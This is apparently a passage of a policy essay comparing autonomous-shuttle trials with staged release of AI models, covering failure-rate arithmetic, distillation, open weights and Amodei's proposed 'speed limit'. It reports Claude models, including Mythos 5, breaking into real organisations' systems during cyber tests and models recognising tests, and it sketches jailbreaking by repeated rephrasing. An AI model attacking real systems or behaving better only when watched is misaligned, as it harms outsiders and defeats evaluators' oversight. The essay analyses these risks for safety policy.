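An agent with 20 tools can use them in 3.2 million different sequences over five steps (20⁵), not counting the different inputs it could give each tool. No developer can survey all of these sequences the way a shuttle operator surveys a street. Scenario-based risk estimates need a list of situations, and nobody has one for a general agent.

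This problem is smaller for AI products with narrow tasks. The lessons from shuttles apply fairly directly to an assistant that can only look up a customer's order and report where it is, because that task is close to a fixed route. They apply only loosely to an agent with a web browser and a company credit card.

#### One update, many users

A new fault in a shuttle can injure a few people on one street, but a new fault in a hosted model may reach every customer on the same day. Suppose customers give a model a million tasks a day, and an update makes it do something harmful in one task out of 100,000. If every customer has the update, the expected number of harmful actions is ten a day. The expected total before the developer notices depends on how many customers have the update and how long the fault takes to discover.

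| Share of users with the update | Found after 1 day | Found after 72 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.1 | 7 |
| 100% | 10 | 720 |

Starting with 1% of users helps a lot if discovery is slow. Fast discovery would help almost as much, but it is hard to achieve with a very small release, because at 1% the first harmful action would occur after ten days on average.

AI models can also produce evidence much faster than shuttles because they are used at a larger scale. Jacksonville's vans needed a year to drive 61,000 miles. A model that completes a million tasks a day could produce enough evidence in three days to show that a given failure occurs in fewer than one in a million tasks, provided that monitors would have caught every instance. Gradual release should therefore work much better for AI models than it did for shuttles when failures are common and easy to recognise. More use would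 not have helped to count failures like the Philadelphia tip, which monitors did not catch.

#### People who try to break the limits

Some people got in the shuttles' way, but few had any reason to make one crash. AI developers, however, have to assume that some users want a harmful result. Suppose a safeguard blocks 99.9% of requests for dangerous help. It will rarely fail if people ask for such help only by accident. But if each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who rephrases the request 3,000 times has a 95% chance of getting through at least once, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. Attackers can also share a phrasing that works, and the safeguard may then fail nearly every time someone uses it.

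Limited access may not contain a model's abilities either. In a distillation attack, a company collects large numbers of answers from a rival's model, often through fraudulent accounts, and trains its own model on them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says that such copies have reached the public without equally strong safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial reason to object to cheap copies, but the safety concern is also reasonable. Anthropic's early evidence suggests that new defences cut the data harvested by 90% to 99%, though a 90% cut would still let a distiller collect a tenth as much as before.

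#### Weights that stay released

A developer can quickly restrict a model it hosts, as Waymo did with its fleet. Once it publishes the model's weights, it can't reverse that stage, because other people have copies and it can't make them install a fix or stop using the model. Hosting the model first can reveal some problems before publication, but users of the published version can remove its safeguards, and the hosted stage gives little evidence about what happens once they do.

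#### Models that recognise a test

A shuttle's software drives the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, but a language model can pick up clues that it is being tested. In Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model sometimes wrote that the situation looked like a test. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will overstate how well it behaves in real use. Suppose testers run 3,000 tasks without a failure, but the model recognised 90% of them as tests. Only the other 300 resemble real use, and the testers may not know which ones they were. The rule of three then puts the upper limit on the failure rate at one in 100, instead of one in 1,000.

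The opposite mistake, taking a real system for part of a test, has already caused trouble. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A model that makes this mistake may follow instructions to attack a real company.

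The misunderstanding explains only part of this. Anthropic later edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely but still took offensive actions. Labelling tests more clearly would help, but it would not have been enough to stop that model.

#### Harm before release

Commissioning a shuttle without passengers protects its later riders, but the equivalent stage for an AI model can already affect outsiders. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the models in the incidents Anthropic first disclosed included an internal research model as well as Mythos 5. Anthropic found three of the four incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It missed the fourth, from January 2026, until August, then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found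 no other case as serious.

Outside testing carries the same danger. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access, which was standard in its cyber tests at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. A staged deployment plan for AI should therefore begin when a developer first connects a model to anything outside the company, rather than when the first customer signs up.

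### The dispute over gradual release

Supporters of gradual release argue that some evidence comes only from real use. OpenAI argued in 2023 that laboratory work cannot predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model. The shuttle trials give this argument considerable support, since the reversing truck in Las Vegas and the difficulties at UNC Charlotte both came to light with only one shuttle in service. Gradual release also gives other people time to prepare. A police department that hears about one false tip can improve its filters before it receives thousands.

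Critics object that the people who bear the risk often haven't agreed to it. Passengers in Columbus chose to board an automated shuttle, but the Philadelphia police did not choose to take part in a test of Claude. The department said that unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families and investigators". Other road users never agreed to the shuttle trials either, but the shuttles were visible, ran on published routes and needed permission from a public authority. Nobody told the website operators about Claude's visits beforehand, so they could not prepare or object.

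A second objection concerns harm too severe to correct afterwards. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people can learn from the mistakes of weaker systems, but not from a sufficiently catastrophic mistake by a stronger one. The arithmetic supports his argument as far as direct evidence goes. To show that a disaster happens in fewer than one in a billion tasks, a developer would need three billion tasks without one, and a single failure during those tasks would be the disaster the developer was trying to prevent.

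Developers can look for warning signs instead, such as a model helping with the first steps of making a weapon or trying to escape from a test environment. Whether this works depends on how closely small failures resemble large ones. Waymo's long period of employee rides did not prevent its cars from later driving into freeway roadworks, but those failures were visible and injured nobody, so Waymo could withdraw. Critics think later, more capable models could behave well until they had the opportunity to do serious damage, which would give developers no such warning. The shuttle trials provide no evidence about that possibility.

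#### Amodei's proposed wait

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed slowing the move from one stage to the next. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers should improve their models' abilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In November, he proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build the next ones.

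Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait before using a new frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, to improve later models. Parekh's newsletter article *AI* (2026) compares the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes for the law with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. Anthropic's own wait could grow over time, according to the Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company has also put off the main training of its next model until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it has paused the general release of new advanced models.

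Waiting before using a new AI model to develop its successor gives staff time to find faults in the model. If a model with an undetected fault writes the code and runs the experiments for its successor, the fault could affect the successor before any customer has used either model. Shuttle planners never had to consider this risk because shuttles do not design later shuttles.

Anthropic's incidents suggest how long discovering a problem could take. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the police tip, which is longer than 14 or 60 days but shorter than 90, and at least six months to discover the January incident. These figures probably overstate the time a focused search would need, because in both cases Anthropic was looking back through old records, and it has since built monitors that act immediately. Even so, 14 days looks short unless staff spend that time searching hard.

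A fixed wait, like Jacksonville's plan to keep attendants for a year, can also end before anyone has learned enough. Amodei's other principles partly address this, since they include risk assessments, testing and evaluators inside the company. Lawmakers could make the 60 to 90 days a minimum by also requiring, for instance, that evaluators finish reviewing a model's internal use before it works on a successor.

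Amodei opposes a complete halt to AI development. He considers a pause infeasible, does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and expects great benefits from the technology. On this view, delay harms people, and Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The shuttle trials don't help in weighing that harm, because a town whose shuttle opened a year late lost very little.

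Critics of the plan mostly ask who should be in charge. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but questions whether the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" and doubts that a race between companies will raise them enough. It supports Amodei's view, however, that federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed, and that AI companies should remain liable for harm they cause.

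The shuttle and robotaxi cases support the critics on this point. EasyMile needed NHTSA's approval to carry passengers again, and Waymo needs California's approval to return to the freeway without a driver. Anthropic, by contrast, set its own 14-day wait and can shorten it without outside approval.
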